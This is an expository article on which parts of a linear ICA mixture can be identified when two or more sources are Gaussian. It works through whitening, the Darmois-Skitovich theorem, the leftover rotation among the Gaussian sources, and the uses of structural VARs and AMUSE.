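# What can be recovered from a linear mixture when several sources are Gaussian

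## The linear mixture model and the special place of Gaussian sources

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals from recordings that each contain a different weighted sum of them. It assumes that the hidden signals are statistically independent, and very little else about the signals or the weights. Researchers use it to clean up electrical recordings of the brain, where every electrode on the scalp picks up a blend of many processes, and to look for hidden factors in images and financial data. If two or more of the hidden signals follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the distribution of the recordings does not determine those signals individually, so collecting more recordings does not help. The non-Gaussian signals can still be recovered.

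### Two voices and two microphones

Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent component analysis*, open their tutorial with a room in which two people speak at once. Two microphones stand in different places, and each records a weighted sum of the two voices:

x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂  and  x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the voices at some instant, x₁ and x₂ are the recordings at that instant, and the weights depend on how far each microphone is from each speaker. If we knew the four weights, we could solve the two equations for the two voices. But the weights are unknown, and infinitely many combinations of weights and voices produce the same recordings, so the problem needs a further assumption. ICA assumes that the voices are independent, meaning that the value of one voice at an instant carries no information about the value of the other. Their joint probability density is then p(s₁,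 s₂) = p₁(s₁)·p₂(s₂).

The general model is x = As, where the vector x holds the observed numbers, the vector s holds the hidden random variables, or sources, and A is the mixing matrix. In terms of the columns of A, x = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ, so column aⱼ is the direction in which source j contributes to x. In the standard case, there are as many observed numbers as sources and A is invertible. Subtracting the average from each observed variable lets us assume that every variable has mean zero.

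To recover a single source, one projects the data x onto a reading direction u, which gives the number u·x. The right reading directions are the rows of A⁻¹, which generally differ from the columns of A. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, the columns of A are (2, 2) and (3, 1). The first source pushes the data along (2, 2), but the direction that recovers it is (−1/4, 3/4), whose dot product is 1 with the first column and 0 with the second.

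The same example illustrates where the information about A comes from. Both sources are uniform, so the pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square evenly. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of A, so with enough data points one could read the directions of the columns from the edges. This would be a poor method in practice, since it works only for uniform sources. Two Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud, which mixing stretches into an ellipse whose axes need not point along the columns of A.

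### Order, sign and scale

A quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observed data determines it. Identifiability is a question about unlimited samples, and it comes before the question of how many samples an algorithm needs.

Strictly speaking, the mixing matrix is never identifiable. Double a column, halve the corresponding source, and the data stay exactly the same. Flipping the sign of both also changes nothing, and neither does listing the sources in another order. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, collects all of this in one identity:

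As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s)

where P is any permutation matrix and Λ is any diagonal matrix without zeros on the diagonal. The right-hand side is again a mixture of independent sources.

These ambiguities matter little, because each recovered signal still contains only one source. Setting every source's variance to 1, as is conventional, removes the scale ambiguity and leaves only the signs and order undetermined. For four sources, this leaves 2⁴ × 4! = 384 equivalent matrices.

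Researchers usually build this tolerance into the definition of identifiability. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as identifiable up to an equivalence relation if any two of its settings that produce the same data distribution are equivalent under that relation. For linear ICA, the relation is equality up to order and scale, where scale includes sign.

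### Uncorrelated is weaker than independent

Two variables are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. Independence implies zero covariance, but the converse is false. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair (y₁, y₂) that takes each of the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4. The covariance is zero, but the variables are dependent, because y₂ must be 0 whenever y₁ = 1. Their squares also show the dependence, since the average of y₁²y₂² is 0, whereas under independence it would equal the average of y₁² times the average of y₂², which is 1/4.

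Jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated. With mean zero and covariance matrix C, their joint density is proportional to exp(−½xᵀC⁻¹x). If the variables are uncorrelated, C is diagonal, so the exponent is a sum with one term for each variable. The density therefore factorises into one function of each variable, which makes the variables independent.

Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are guaranteed to be independent only when they are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every linear combination of them is Gaussian. TU Berlin's *Uncorrelated Implies Independent* gives a counterexample in which x₁ is a standard Gaussian and x₂ is x₁ multiplied by a fair random sign. Each variable is Gaussian on its own and the two are uncorrelated, but they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value. They are not jointly Gaussian because their sum is zero with probability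 1/2, which is impossible for a non-constant Gaussian variable.

### Whitening

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the data identity covariance, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. ICA algorithms commonly start with it because it solves much of the problem with little computation.

With independent sources of unit variance, the covariance of the data is C = AAᵀ. We estimate C from the data and replace x with x′ = C^(−1/2)x. The new mixing matrix is A′ = C^(−1/2)A, and the new data have covariance A′A′ᵀ = I. Since A′ is square, it is therefore orthogonal, which makes it a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The reflection only affects signs, which are ambiguous anyway, so only a rotation remains to be found.

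A general n × n matrix has n² free entries, while an orthogonal one has n(n−1)/2 degrees of freedom. In two dimensions this leaves a single angle, and in four dimensions the count drops from 16 to 6. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is also its transpose, so the direction used to read out a source is now the same as that source's column.

Covariance gives no further information after whitening, because rotating whitened data leaves the covariance equal to the identity. Principal component analysis, an older technique that finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, uses only covariance and so cannot determine the remaining rotation. Comon (1994), in *Independent component analysis, A new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis because the older technique can impose independence only up to second order. Determining the rotation requires features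 of the data beyond variances and covariances. Gaussian sources have no such features, so one can rotate them among themselves without changing the data distribution.

### Excess kurtosis and the characteristic function

The simplest such feature for many sources is excess kurtosis. For a variable y with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurt(y) = E[(y − μ)⁴]/σ⁴ − 3

where E denotes the average over the distribution. Subtracting 3 sets the Gaussian value to zero. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, has excess kurtosis 3, and the uniform distribution has −1.2. The lowest possible value is −2, for a fair coin with two outcomes.

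Excess kurtosis behaves simply under mixing. If the sources are independent with unit variance, and the weights wⱼ have squares that add up to 1, then

kurt(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) = w₁⁴kurt(s₁) + … + wₙ⁴kurt(sₙ)

Fourth powers of numbers below 1 are small, so mixing tends to pull excess kurtosis towards zero. An equal mixture of two Laplace sources has excess kurtosis 1.5, half that of either source. This makes precise the idea that sums look more Gaussian than their parts. To undo the mixing, many ICA algorithms search for directions in which the data look least Gaussian.

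But a variable with zero excess kurtosis need not be Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja describe the exceptions as very rare, though Forré gives a simple one. Let y equal √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 3, so its excess kurtosis is zero even though it takes only three values. A theorem about identifiability therefore needs a fuller description of a distribution than one moment gives.

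The characteristic function of a random variable y is φ(t) = E[exp(ity)], where i is the imaginary unit. For a random vector x it is φ(t) = E[exp(i t·x)], where t is also a vector. It exists for every distribution, including those with infinite moments, and two distributions with the same characteristic function at every t are identical.

It suits mixtures because it turns independent sums into products. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the average of a product is the product of the averages. Hence φ for y₁ + y₂ is φ₁(t)·φ₂(t). In the mixture model t·x = (a₁·t)s₁ + … + (aₙ·t)sₙ, so

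φₓ(t) = φ₁(a₁·t) × … × φₙ(aₙ·t)

Each source contributes one factor, which depends on t only through that source's column of A. Whether A is identifiable therefore depends on whether the product can split into such factors in more than one way.

### At most one Gaussian source

The classical theorem covers the square case x = As, where A is invertible and the sources are independent and nonconstant. If at most one source is Gaussian, then every other way of writing x as an invertible mixture of independent sources has a mixing matrix of the form APΛ, where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is an invertible diagonal matrix. The mixing matrix and the sources are therefore identifiable up to order, sign and scale. This is false if two or more sources are Gaussian. The theorem assumes nothing about kurtosis and does not require any moments to exist.

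One Gaussian source is harmless, although two are not. In whitened coordinates, the columns are perpendicular to each other, so once all the others are known, the last is determined up to its sign.

The mathematics is much older than ICA. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) traces the link between independence and the Gaussian distribution back to James Clerk Maxwell's nineteenth-century work on molecular velocities. In 1936 Harald Cramér proved Paul Lévy's conjecture that a sum of independent variables can be Gaussian only if each of the variables is. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich then separately proved the result that matters most here, Darmois in 1953 and Skitovich in 1953 or 1954 (references differ on the year). If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then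 every non-constant variable with non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

Engineers came to the problem separately. In 1985, Bernard Ans, Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten showed that a network with nonlinear units could separate mixed signals. According to Pavan and Miranda, researchers at the time had little idea why such methods worked. Pierre Comon explained why in the early 1990s by applying the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to the outputs of a separating system. If those outputs are independent but still mixed, some sources appear in more than one output, and those sources must be Gaussian. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest that ICA caught on so late because most of classical statistics assumed Gaussian variables, which ruled out the method.

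### Partial identifiability and a four-source example

When the theorem's condition fails, the model as a whole is not identifiable, but parts of it can be. A model is partially identifiable if the data distribution determines some of its parameters, or some functions of them, but not others. Statisticians encountered this long before ICA, when fitting a straight line to two variables that are both measured with error. If everything is Gaussian, the data only narrow the slope to an interval. Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 that the slope is identifiable if the true explanatory variable is non-Gaussian.

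When a mixture has several Gaussian sources, a rotation among those sources remains undetermined. In a small example, an invertible 4 × 4 matrix mixes four independent sources of unit variance.

| Source | Distribution | Excess kurtosis | Characteristic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Laplace | 3 | 1/(1 + t²/2) |
| s₂ | Uniform between −√3 and √3 | −1.2 | sin(√3t)/(√3t) |
| s₃ | Gaussian | 0 | exp(−t²/2) |
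| s₄ | Gaussian | 0 | exp(−t²/2) |

The classical theorem allows at most one Gaussian source, so it does not cover this mixture, which has two. The difficulty comes from the two Gaussian factors. Their product is exp(−½[(a₃·t)² + (a₄·t)²]), which depends on the last two columns only through a sum of squares, whereas the Laplace and uniform factors depend on a₁·t and a₂·t separately.

After whitening, a reading direction of length 1 gives a combination w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄, whose excess kurtosis is 3w₁⁴ − 1.2w₂⁴. This is 3 when reading only the Laplace source and about 0.11 when weighting all four sources equally. It is exactly zero in some directions that involve no Gaussian source. With weights of about 0.62 on the Laplace source and 0.78 on the uniform one, the positive and negative contributions cancel. By Cramér's theorem that combination cannot be Gaussian, so a search based on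 kurtosis alone would misclassify it as a Gaussian direction.

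## Why the non-Gaussian sources can still be separated

The distribution of a mixture x = As determines the column of A for every non-Gaussian source, up to order, sign and scale, no matter how many other sources are Gaussian. If A is also square and invertible, the distribution determines the reading directions of the non-Gaussian sources too. We can then compute the values of these sources for every data point, and only the Gaussian sources remain mixed with each other.

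This matters in practice because data often contain more than one source of noise. Virta, Nordhausen and Oja (2016), in *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components*, write the data as x = μ + Ω₁s + Ω₂n, where μ is the mean, s holds the non-Gaussian sources and n holds the Gaussian ones, which they treat as noise. The columns of Ω₁ are identifiable up to sign and order, but Ω₂ is identifiable only up to a rotation.

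A source's variance does not determine whether it is Gaussian. Analysts often discard low-variance directions with principal component analysis (PCA) before they run ICA, which can remove non-Gaussian sources. *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood* (2015) describes a method that searches for non-Gaussian components directly. On brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, the method found artefacts that PCA followed by ICA missed.

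### Minimising mutual information

Boscolo, Pan and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis*, extended the classical theorem to mixtures with several Gaussian sources. They proved that minimising mutual information, a criterion already standard in ICA, can always separate all the non-Gaussian sources up to scale and order. The same optimisation separates every source when only one is Gaussian, but extracts only the non-Gaussian sources when several are Gaussian.

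Mutual information measures how far a set of variables is from being independent. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the variables are independent. For outputs y₁, …, yₙ it equals

I(y) = h(y₁) + … + h(yₙ) − h(y)

where h(y) = −E[log p(y)] is the differential entropy of a variable with density p, a measure of how spread out the distribution is.

Younes (2025) explains in *Introduction to Machine Learning* that whitening simplifies the problem. If the data are white and the outputs are y = Wx with W orthogonal, the joint entropy h(y) is the same for every W, so minimising mutual information means minimising the sum of the outputs' separate entropies. Among variables with variance 1, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, about 1.419 with natural logarithms. A variable's negentropy is the difference between this maximum and its own entropy, and it is zero only for a Gaussian. The best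 W therefore maximises the total negentropy of the outputs.

In the four-source example, the Laplace source has negentropy 0.072, the uniform source has 0.176, and each Gaussian source has zero, so perfect separation gives a total of about 0.249. Rotating the two Gaussian outputs among themselves leaves this total unchanged, so a family of matrices attains the optimum.

Every matrix in that family still gives the same two non-Gaussian outputs, up to order and sign. The outputs can be written as y = Us, where U is orthogonal because the outputs and the sources both have identity covariance. At the optimum the outputs are independent, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem any source with non-zero weight in two of them is Gaussian. The column of U for each non-Gaussian source therefore has a single non-zero entry. The rows and columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1, so that entry is 1 or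 −1 and every other entry in its row is zero. The corresponding output is therefore that source alone, up to sign. The remaining outputs contain only Gaussian sources.

Virta and colleagues also use the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, but they compare only mixtures of the non-Gaussian sources with one another, so their proof assumes the split between the non-Gaussian and Gaussian parts. A proof that uses the whole orthogonal matrix also establishes that split.

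The argument uses only the pairwise independence of the outputs. Younes finds it striking that this condition, which is usually weaker than joint independence, suffices in the classical case. It also suffices here for extracting the non-Gaussian sources.

The guarantee applies to mutual information itself, which is hard to estimate from samples, so practical methods use approximations. These can have the same weakness as kurtosis. For a symmetric variable of variance 1, an approximation that Comon proposed reduces to the squared excess kurtosis divided by 48. This gives 0.188 for the Laplace source and 0.03 for the uniform one, which reverses their true order. For the three-valued variable with zero excess kurtosis from the previous section, it gives zero, the same value as for a Gaussian.

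### Comparing two descriptions of the same data

The whitening argument needs finite variances and a square mixing matrix. A more general theorem, which Forré restates from a 1973 monograph by Kagan, Linnik and Rao, needs neither. It compares two descriptions of the same data:

x = a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ + μ  and  x = b₁r₁ + … + bₘrₘ + ν

Here μ and ν are constant vectors. Within each description, the sources are independent and non-constant. The columns in each description are non-zero, and no two are proportional. The descriptions may have different numbers of sources, and either number may exceed the dimension of x.

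Each column bₗ of the second description then falls into one of two cases:

- If bₗ is not proportional to any column of the first description, its source rₗ is Gaussian.
- If bₗ = λaⱼ for some column aⱼ, the characteristic functions of rₗ and sⱼ satisfy φ(λt) = φ′(t)·exp(g(t)) near t = 0, where φ belongs to rₗ, φ′ belongs to sⱼ, and g is a polynomial. In particular, rₗ is Gaussian if and only if sⱼ is.

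A non-Gaussian source in one description must therefore have a non-Gaussian partner in the other, with a column along the same line.

The condition on proportional columns is unavoidable. If two sources share the column a, they contribute a(s₁ + s₂) to x. Since x depends on them only through their sum, they count as a single source.

The Darmois–Skitovich theorem is a special case in two dimensions. Suppose two outputs are independent, and each is a weighted sum of the same hidden sources. We can describe the pair using either the outputs as sources, with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the hidden sources. A hidden source with weight α in one output and β in the other has the column (α, β). If both weights are non-zero, this column is proportional to neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1), so the source is Gaussian.

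### How the proof works

The proof combines the two descriptions into one equation and then removes its terms one by one.

Both descriptions give the same characteristic function for x, as a product with one factor per source. Near t = 0 every factor is close to 1, so one can take logarithms, which turns the products into sums:

[ψ₁(a₁·t) + … + ψₖ(aₖ·t)] − [χ₁(b₁·t) + … + χₘ(bₘ·t)] = i(ν − μ)·t

where ψⱼ and χₗ are the logarithms of the characteristic functions of sⱼ and rₗ.

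Next, we take finite differences, where the difference of a function F along a small vector h is F(t + h) − F(t). The term ψⱼ(aⱼ·t) depends on t only through aⱼ·t, so its difference is zero whenever h is perpendicular to aⱼ. Let b be a column of the second description that is not proportional to any column of the first. For every other column d in either description, some vector h is perpendicular to d but not to b. Taking one difference along each of these vectors h removes every term except the one that belongs to b. These differences also remove the linear term on the right-hand side, since any two are enough to do so.

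This leaves the repeated differences of χ, the logarithm of the characteristic function for the source of b, equal to zero near the origin. They are zero for all sufficiently small steps, because each h can be shortened freely. By a result dating back to Maurice Fréchet in 1909, a continuous function whose m-fold differences all vanish is a polynomial of degree at most m − 1. The characteristic function of the source is therefore the exponential of a polynomial.

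The last step uses a theorem that Józef Marcinkiewicz published in 1939. If a variable's characteristic function is the exponential of a polynomial, the polynomial has degree at most 2 and the variable is Gaussian or constant. Since the source is not constant, it is Gaussian.

If b is instead proportional to a column a of the first description, every h that removes one of their two terms also removes the other. We therefore keep both terms, and the same steps show that their difference is a polynomial, which is the g in the second case of the theorem.

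A small example shows the differences at work. Suppose two centred sources in the plane have columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and someone proposes the columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead. The equation becomes

ψ₁(t₁) + ψ₂(t₂) = χ₁((t₁ + t₂)/√2) + χ₂((t₁ − t₂)/√2)

A step in t₁ alone removes ψ₂, a step in t₂ alone removes ψ₁, and an equal step in both removes χ₂. The third-order differences of χ₁ are therefore zero, so χ₁ is at most quadratic and its source is Gaussian. With four sources in each description, there are seven other columns to remove, so the differences show only that the polynomial has degree at most 6. Marcinkiewicz's theorem is then needed to reduce this bound to 2.

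One can see why higher degrees fail by trying φ(t) = exp(−t²/2 − ct⁴). If c is negative, φ(t) grows beyond 1 for large t, which is impossible for an average of numbers of absolute value 1. If c is positive, the contradiction appears at complex arguments. Were φ the characteristic function of a variable y, then φ(v + iw) would be the average of exp(ivy)·exp(−wy). The first factor has absolute value 1, so |φ(v + iw)| could not exceed φ(iw), the average of exp(−wy) alone. But the formula gives

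|φ(v + iw)| / φ(iw) = exp(v²(6cw² − cv² − ½))

which exceeds 1 once w is large enough.

The proof only uses values of t near zero, where the logarithms are sure to exist. Knowing a characteristic function only near zero is not normally enough to identify the distribution. Forré gives an example of a continuous and a discrete distribution whose characteristic functions coincide for every t between −1 and 1. Marcinkiewicz's theorem avoids this problem because it requires the polynomial form only near zero but gives a conclusion about the whole distribution.

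### Any number of Gaussian sources, and more sources than dimensions

To apply the theorem to mixtures with many Gaussian sources, Forré collects those sources in a single Gaussian vector e:

x = a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ + e

The sources sⱼ are now all non-Gaussian and independent of each other and of e. The vector e may have any covariance matrix, including zero. Forré proves that any two such descriptions of x have the same number of non-Gaussian sources, and that the mixing matrices for these sources satisfy A₂ = A₁PΛ, where P reorders the columns and Λ rescales them, as in the classical theorem.

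For the proof, he splits e back into independent Gaussian sources, each with its own column. If e varies in at least two dimensions, there are many ways to do this, and at least one gives no column proportional to that of a non-Gaussian source. If e varies only along some aⱼ, it merges with sⱼ, and the sum is still non-Gaussian by Cramér's theorem. The comparison of columns then pairs each non-Gaussian column in one description with exactly one in the other.

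The proof still works when there are more sources than dimensions. For example, if three non-Gaussian sources are mixed in the plane with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the columns are identifiable, but no linear projection recovers the sources' values. Isolating the first source would require a nonzero direction perpendicular to both (0, 1) and (1, 1), and none exists. Projecting onto any nonzero direction gives a mixture of at least two sources.

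Identifying the whole mixing matrix, including any Gaussian columns, is harder. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, point out that the rule of at most one Gaussian source applies only when there are no more sources than observed variables. When there are more sources, they give a necessary and sufficient condition for the mixing matrix to be identifiable. The non-Gaussian columns can be identified without this condition, as long as no two of them are proportional.

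In this general setting, the columns are identifiable but the distributions of the sources may not be, because some of the Gaussian noise in e could belong to a source instead. If the mixture is square and invertible and has no added noise, this ambiguity disappears, and both the values and the distributions of the non-Gaussian sources are identifiable.

### Which projections are exactly Gaussian

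Cramér's theorem gives a simple test for whether a reading direction picks up any non-Gaussian source. For x = a₁s₁ + … + aₖsₖ + e, the projection is

u·x = (u·a₁)s₁ + … + (u·aₖ)sₖ + u·e

The projection u·x is exactly Gaussian if and only if u is perpendicular to every non-Gaussian column. (A constant counts as a Gaussian with variance zero.)

If u is perpendicular to all the columns aⱼ, then u·x equals u·e, which is Gaussian. For the converse, suppose that u·x is Gaussian but u·a₁ is not zero. Then u·x is the sum of two independent parts, (u·a₁)s₁ and the remaining terms. By Cramér's theorem both parts are Gaussian, so s₁ is Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that s₁ is non-Gaussian. The test works for any number of sources and does not require them to have finite moments.

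In the four-source example, the direction that mixes only the Laplace and uniform sources and has zero excess kurtosis fails this test. The average sixth power of its projection is about 18.3, compared with 15 for a standard Gaussian, which confirms that the projection is not Gaussian.

The vectors u that pass the test are exactly those perpendicular to the non-Gaussian columns, so they form a subspace. In p dimensions, if the non-Gaussian columns span r dimensions, this subspace has dimension p − r. If they span the whole space, as three columns in a plane can, no non-zero projection is exactly Gaussian.

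Before whitening, these reading directions generally differ from the columns of the Gaussian sources. In the earlier example with columns (2, 2) and (3, 1), if only the second source is Gaussian, the projection is Gaussian along (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (2, 2) but does not point along (3, 1). With unit-variance sources, the covariance matrix C = AAᵀ has rows (13, 7) and (7, 5), so C(1, −1) = (6, 2), which points along (3, 1). In general, Cu is the sum of the terms aⱼ(aⱼ·u), and only the Gaussian columns contribute when the projection along u is Gaussian. After whitening, C is the identity, so in the square case the Gaussian reading directions and the Gaussian columns span the same subspace.

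The converse requires the sources to be independent. If they depend on one another, a single Gaussian projection does not prove that the direction contains only Gaussian sources. In the earlier random-sign example, both coordinates are exactly Gaussian, but they are not jointly Gaussian.

The test is also for exact Gaussianity, so a projection can fail it by a very small margin. For example, an equal mixture of 100 Laplace sources has excess kurtosis 0.03, so it is not Gaussian, but distinguishing it from a Gaussian would take many samples.

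### What is recovered in the four-source mixture

Suppose the four-source data are white and have a second square mixing matrix. Its columns must include a₁ and a₂, the columns of the Laplace and uniform sources, up to order and sign. It can have (a₃ + a₄)/√2 and (a₃ − a₄)/√2 in place of the Gaussian columns a₃ and a₄. These new columns match no original column, so their sources must be Gaussian. The matrix cannot include (a₁ + a₃)/√2, because the columns of a whitened square mixture are perpendicular to each other and this column is not perpendicular to a₁.

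By the Cramér test, a projection is exactly Gaussian only if it gives zero weight to both the Laplace and the uniform source. The directions that meet this condition form the plane spanned by a₃ and a₄. A direction just outside the plane, with weight 0.1 on the Laplace source and the rest on Gaussian sources, gives a projection with an excess kurtosis of only 0.0003, but that projection is still not exactly Gaussian.

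With every source scaled to variance 1, the distribution of the data determines the following:

| Quantity | Identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Number of non-Gaussian sources | Yes |
| Columns a₁ and a₂ | Yes, up to order and sign |
| Values of s₁ and s₂ at each data point | Yes, up to order and sign |
| Plane spanned by a₃ and a₄ | Yes |
| Combined Gaussian contribution a₃s₃ + a₄s₄ at each data point | Yes |
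| Columns a₃ and a₄ individually | No |
| Values of s₃ and s₄ individually | No |

The combined Gaussian contribution is identifiable because it equals x − a₁s₁ − a₂s₂. If a column has the wrong sign, so does its source, and the two errors cancel in their product. This determines each data point's exact position in the Gaussian plane, but not which axes in that plane belong to the original sources.

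## The rotation left inside the Gaussian part, and what can remove it

In the four-source mixture, the data distribution determines the plane of the two Gaussian sources but not their axes within it. The same happens with any number g of Gaussian sources. Once we scale them to variance 1, we can apply any g × g orthogonal matrix to them without changing the distribution of the data. To fix the axes, we need information beyond that distribution, such as the time order of the data points or the knowledge that each source affects only a few observed variables.

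### Why any orthogonal matrix works

Put the columns of the Gaussian sources in a matrix G and the sources themselves in a vector z, so that together they contribute Gz to the data. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

Gz = (GQ)(Qᵀz)

The vector Qᵀz is jointly Gaussian because it is a linear function of z, and its covariance is QᵀQ = I. Its entries are therefore uncorrelated and, because they are jointly Gaussian, independent. The non-Gaussian sources are unchanged and remain independent of the new Gaussian ones. So GQ is another valid set of columns and Qᵀz another valid set of sources. Forré stresses that the exception for Gaussian sources is real and not due to a weakness in the proofs.

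In the square case, the data distribution determines G up to right multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. The Gaussian sources contribute the factor exp(−½tᵀGGᵀt) to the characteristic function of x, and the data distribution determines this factor and therefore GGᵀ. Suppose another matrix H has the same number of columns as G and HHᵀ = GGᵀ. The columns of H span the same space as those of G, so H = GM for some square matrix M. Then GMMᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, and because the columns of G are linearly independent, MMᵀ = I, so M is orthogonal.

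Q has g(g−1)/2 continuous parameters, by the same count as for whitening. Its g² entries must satisfy g conditions that give the columns length 1 and g(g−1)/2 conditions that make them perpendicular to each other. This leaves one angle undetermined for two Gaussian sources and 4,950 for 100. In the four-source example, the two non-Gaussian columns fix five of the six parameters that remain after whitening.

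### Different columns with the same covariance

Take two Gaussian sources of variance 1 and the mixing matrix A = diag(2, 1), whose columns are (2, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying A on the right by a 45-degree rotation gives the columns

(√2, 1/√2) ≈ (1.41, 0.71)  and  (−√2, 1/√2) ≈ (−1.41, 0.71)

The rotation acts on the sources before A stretches them, so the columns do not turn rigidly. They now point at about 27 and 153 degrees from the horizontal, and their dot product is −1.5, so they are not perpendicular. The variance of x₁ is still 2 + 2 = 4, the variance of x₂ is still ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is still 1 − 1 = 0, so both matrices give the covariance matrix diag(4, 1). A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance, so the two data distributions are identical.

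Rotating by other angles gives more such pairs. The tip of either column can lie anywhere on the ellipse x₁²/4 + x₂² = 1, and its position determines the other column up to sign. If the sources were uniform instead, data mixed by A would fill a rectangle and data mixed by the turned matrix would fill a rhombus, so the two matrices could be told apart from the data.

### Principal axes are a convention

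The rotation does not change anything that depends on G only through GGᵀ. This includes the subspace spanned by the Gaussian columns, the covariance inside it, and the variance of the Gaussian part along any reading direction. In the example, the variance along (0.6, 0.8) is 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 2.08, whichever mixing matrix is true.

Principal component analysis can choose axes inside the subspace, but in the example it returns the horizontal and vertical axes even if the turned matrix produced the data. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, write the mixing matrix as UΛVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Λ is diagonal. The covariance is then UΛ²Uᵀ, which does not depend on V. U contains the principal axes and Λ the spread along each, so treating the principal axes as the source columns amounts to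 assuming that V is the identity, up to order and sign. That holds only if the true columns are perpendicular, and the covariance does not determine whether they are.

Principal axes also depend on the units of measurement. If we double every value of x₂ in the example, the covariance becomes 4I, so every direction is a principal axis. The true columns change only in their second entries, which double. Principal axes are still a convenient way to describe the Gaussian part, but they do not recover the sources.

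### Economic models with several Gaussian shocks

Economists face the same rotation in structural vector autoregressions. They use these models to predict several economic variables from their past values, and they attribute the prediction errors u to independent shocks ε, such as a sudden rise in financial uncertainty. In the equation u = Bε, B is the mixing matrix, and each of its columns gives the immediate effect of one shock on every variable. Economists use these columns to calculate how the economy responds to a shock over the following months.

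*Two Gaussians, Too Many* (Junare, 2026) simulated a model with three shocks, of which none, one or two were Gaussian. With at most one Gaussian shock, the estimates of B centred on the true values, and the confidence intervals contained those values about as often as they should. With two, the estimates for the Gaussian columns clustered around two separate values, and the confidence intervals missed the true values far too often. The non-Gaussian column is still identifiable in that case, so a researcher could still trust the estimated effects of that shock, and so is the combined variance that the two Gaussian shocks contribute to each variable.

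Many studies try to rule out this problem by testing the prediction errors for normality. Junare argues that the prediction errors are the wrong thing to test. They are weighted sums of the shocks, so by Cramér's theorem a single non-Gaussian shock can make all three errors non-Gaussian even when the other two shocks are Gaussian. In simulations where one shock was Gaussian and another nearly so, the normality test detected the problem less often as the sample grew.

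Junare instead re-estimates B on many resampled datasets. If at most one shock is Gaussian, the estimates follow a nearly normal distribution in large samples, so a clear departure from normality indicates that the model is not identifiable. Testing each entry of B separately can also locate the affected columns, though this takes large samples. When Junare applied the test to a published model of financial uncertainty, real activity and macroeconomic uncertainty, it did not reject identifiability at the 5% level. This result does not establish that at most one shock is Gaussian, because the test can miss a second Gaussian shock in small samples.

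Economic theory can sometimes fix the rotation, so *Structural Analysis of Vector Autoregressive Models* (2023) goes too far in describing non-Gaussian shocks as the only way to ensure identification. Two Gaussian shocks leave one free angle, so one restriction can be enough. If theory implies that one of these shocks cannot affect a certain variable immediately, the corresponding entry of B is zero. That zero determines the angle, up to signs, as long as the other Gaussian shock does affect that variable. g Gaussian shocks require g(g−1)/2 such restrictions, and the conclusions are only as reliable as the theory behind them.

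### Sources with different patterns in time

The rotation argument assumes that the data points are independent draws from the same distribution, so their order doesn't matter. In a recording, however, successive values are usually related. The lag-one autocorrelation of a source is the correlation between its value at one time step and the next. If two Gaussian sources have different autocorrelations, we can use the difference to tell them apart.

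AMUSE, a method that Tong and colleagues introduced in 1990, does this in four steps:

1. Whiten the data. The whitened data are x′ₜ = Qsₜ, where Q is an unknown orthogonal matrix.
2. Compute the lagged covariance M = E[x′ₜx′ₜ₊₁ᵀ]. If different sources are uncorrelated at this lag as well, M = QΛQᵀ, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the sources' autocorrelations.
3. Find the eigenvectors of M. If the autocorrelations are all different, the eigenvectors are the columns of Q, up to order and sign.
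4. Undo the whitening to obtain the columns of A.

Suppose the turned matrix from the earlier example mixes two sources with autocorrelations 0.9 and 0.1. Whitening halves x₁ and leaves a rotation of 45 degrees. The lagged covariance M has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.9, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.1. Doubling their first entries undoes the whitening and gives (√2, 1/√2) and (−√2, 1/√2), the columns of the turned matrix. If diag(2, 1) had mixed the sources instead, M would have been diagonal.

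Now suppose both sources have autocorrelation 0.5. Then M = Q(0.5I)Qᵀ = 0.5I for every Q. Because the eigenvalue is repeated, every direction is an eigenvector, and M no longer determines the rotation.

A different lag may still separate the sources. Miettinen and colleagues illustrate their work with three simulated series. In the first, each value depends on the previous two, with weights 0.9 and 0.09. In the second, it depends on the value three steps earlier, with weight −0.99. In the third, it depends on the value two steps earlier, with weight 0.3. All three also receive fresh noise at every step. These weights imply the following autocorrelations:

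| Lag | First series | Second series | Third series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −0.99 | 0 |

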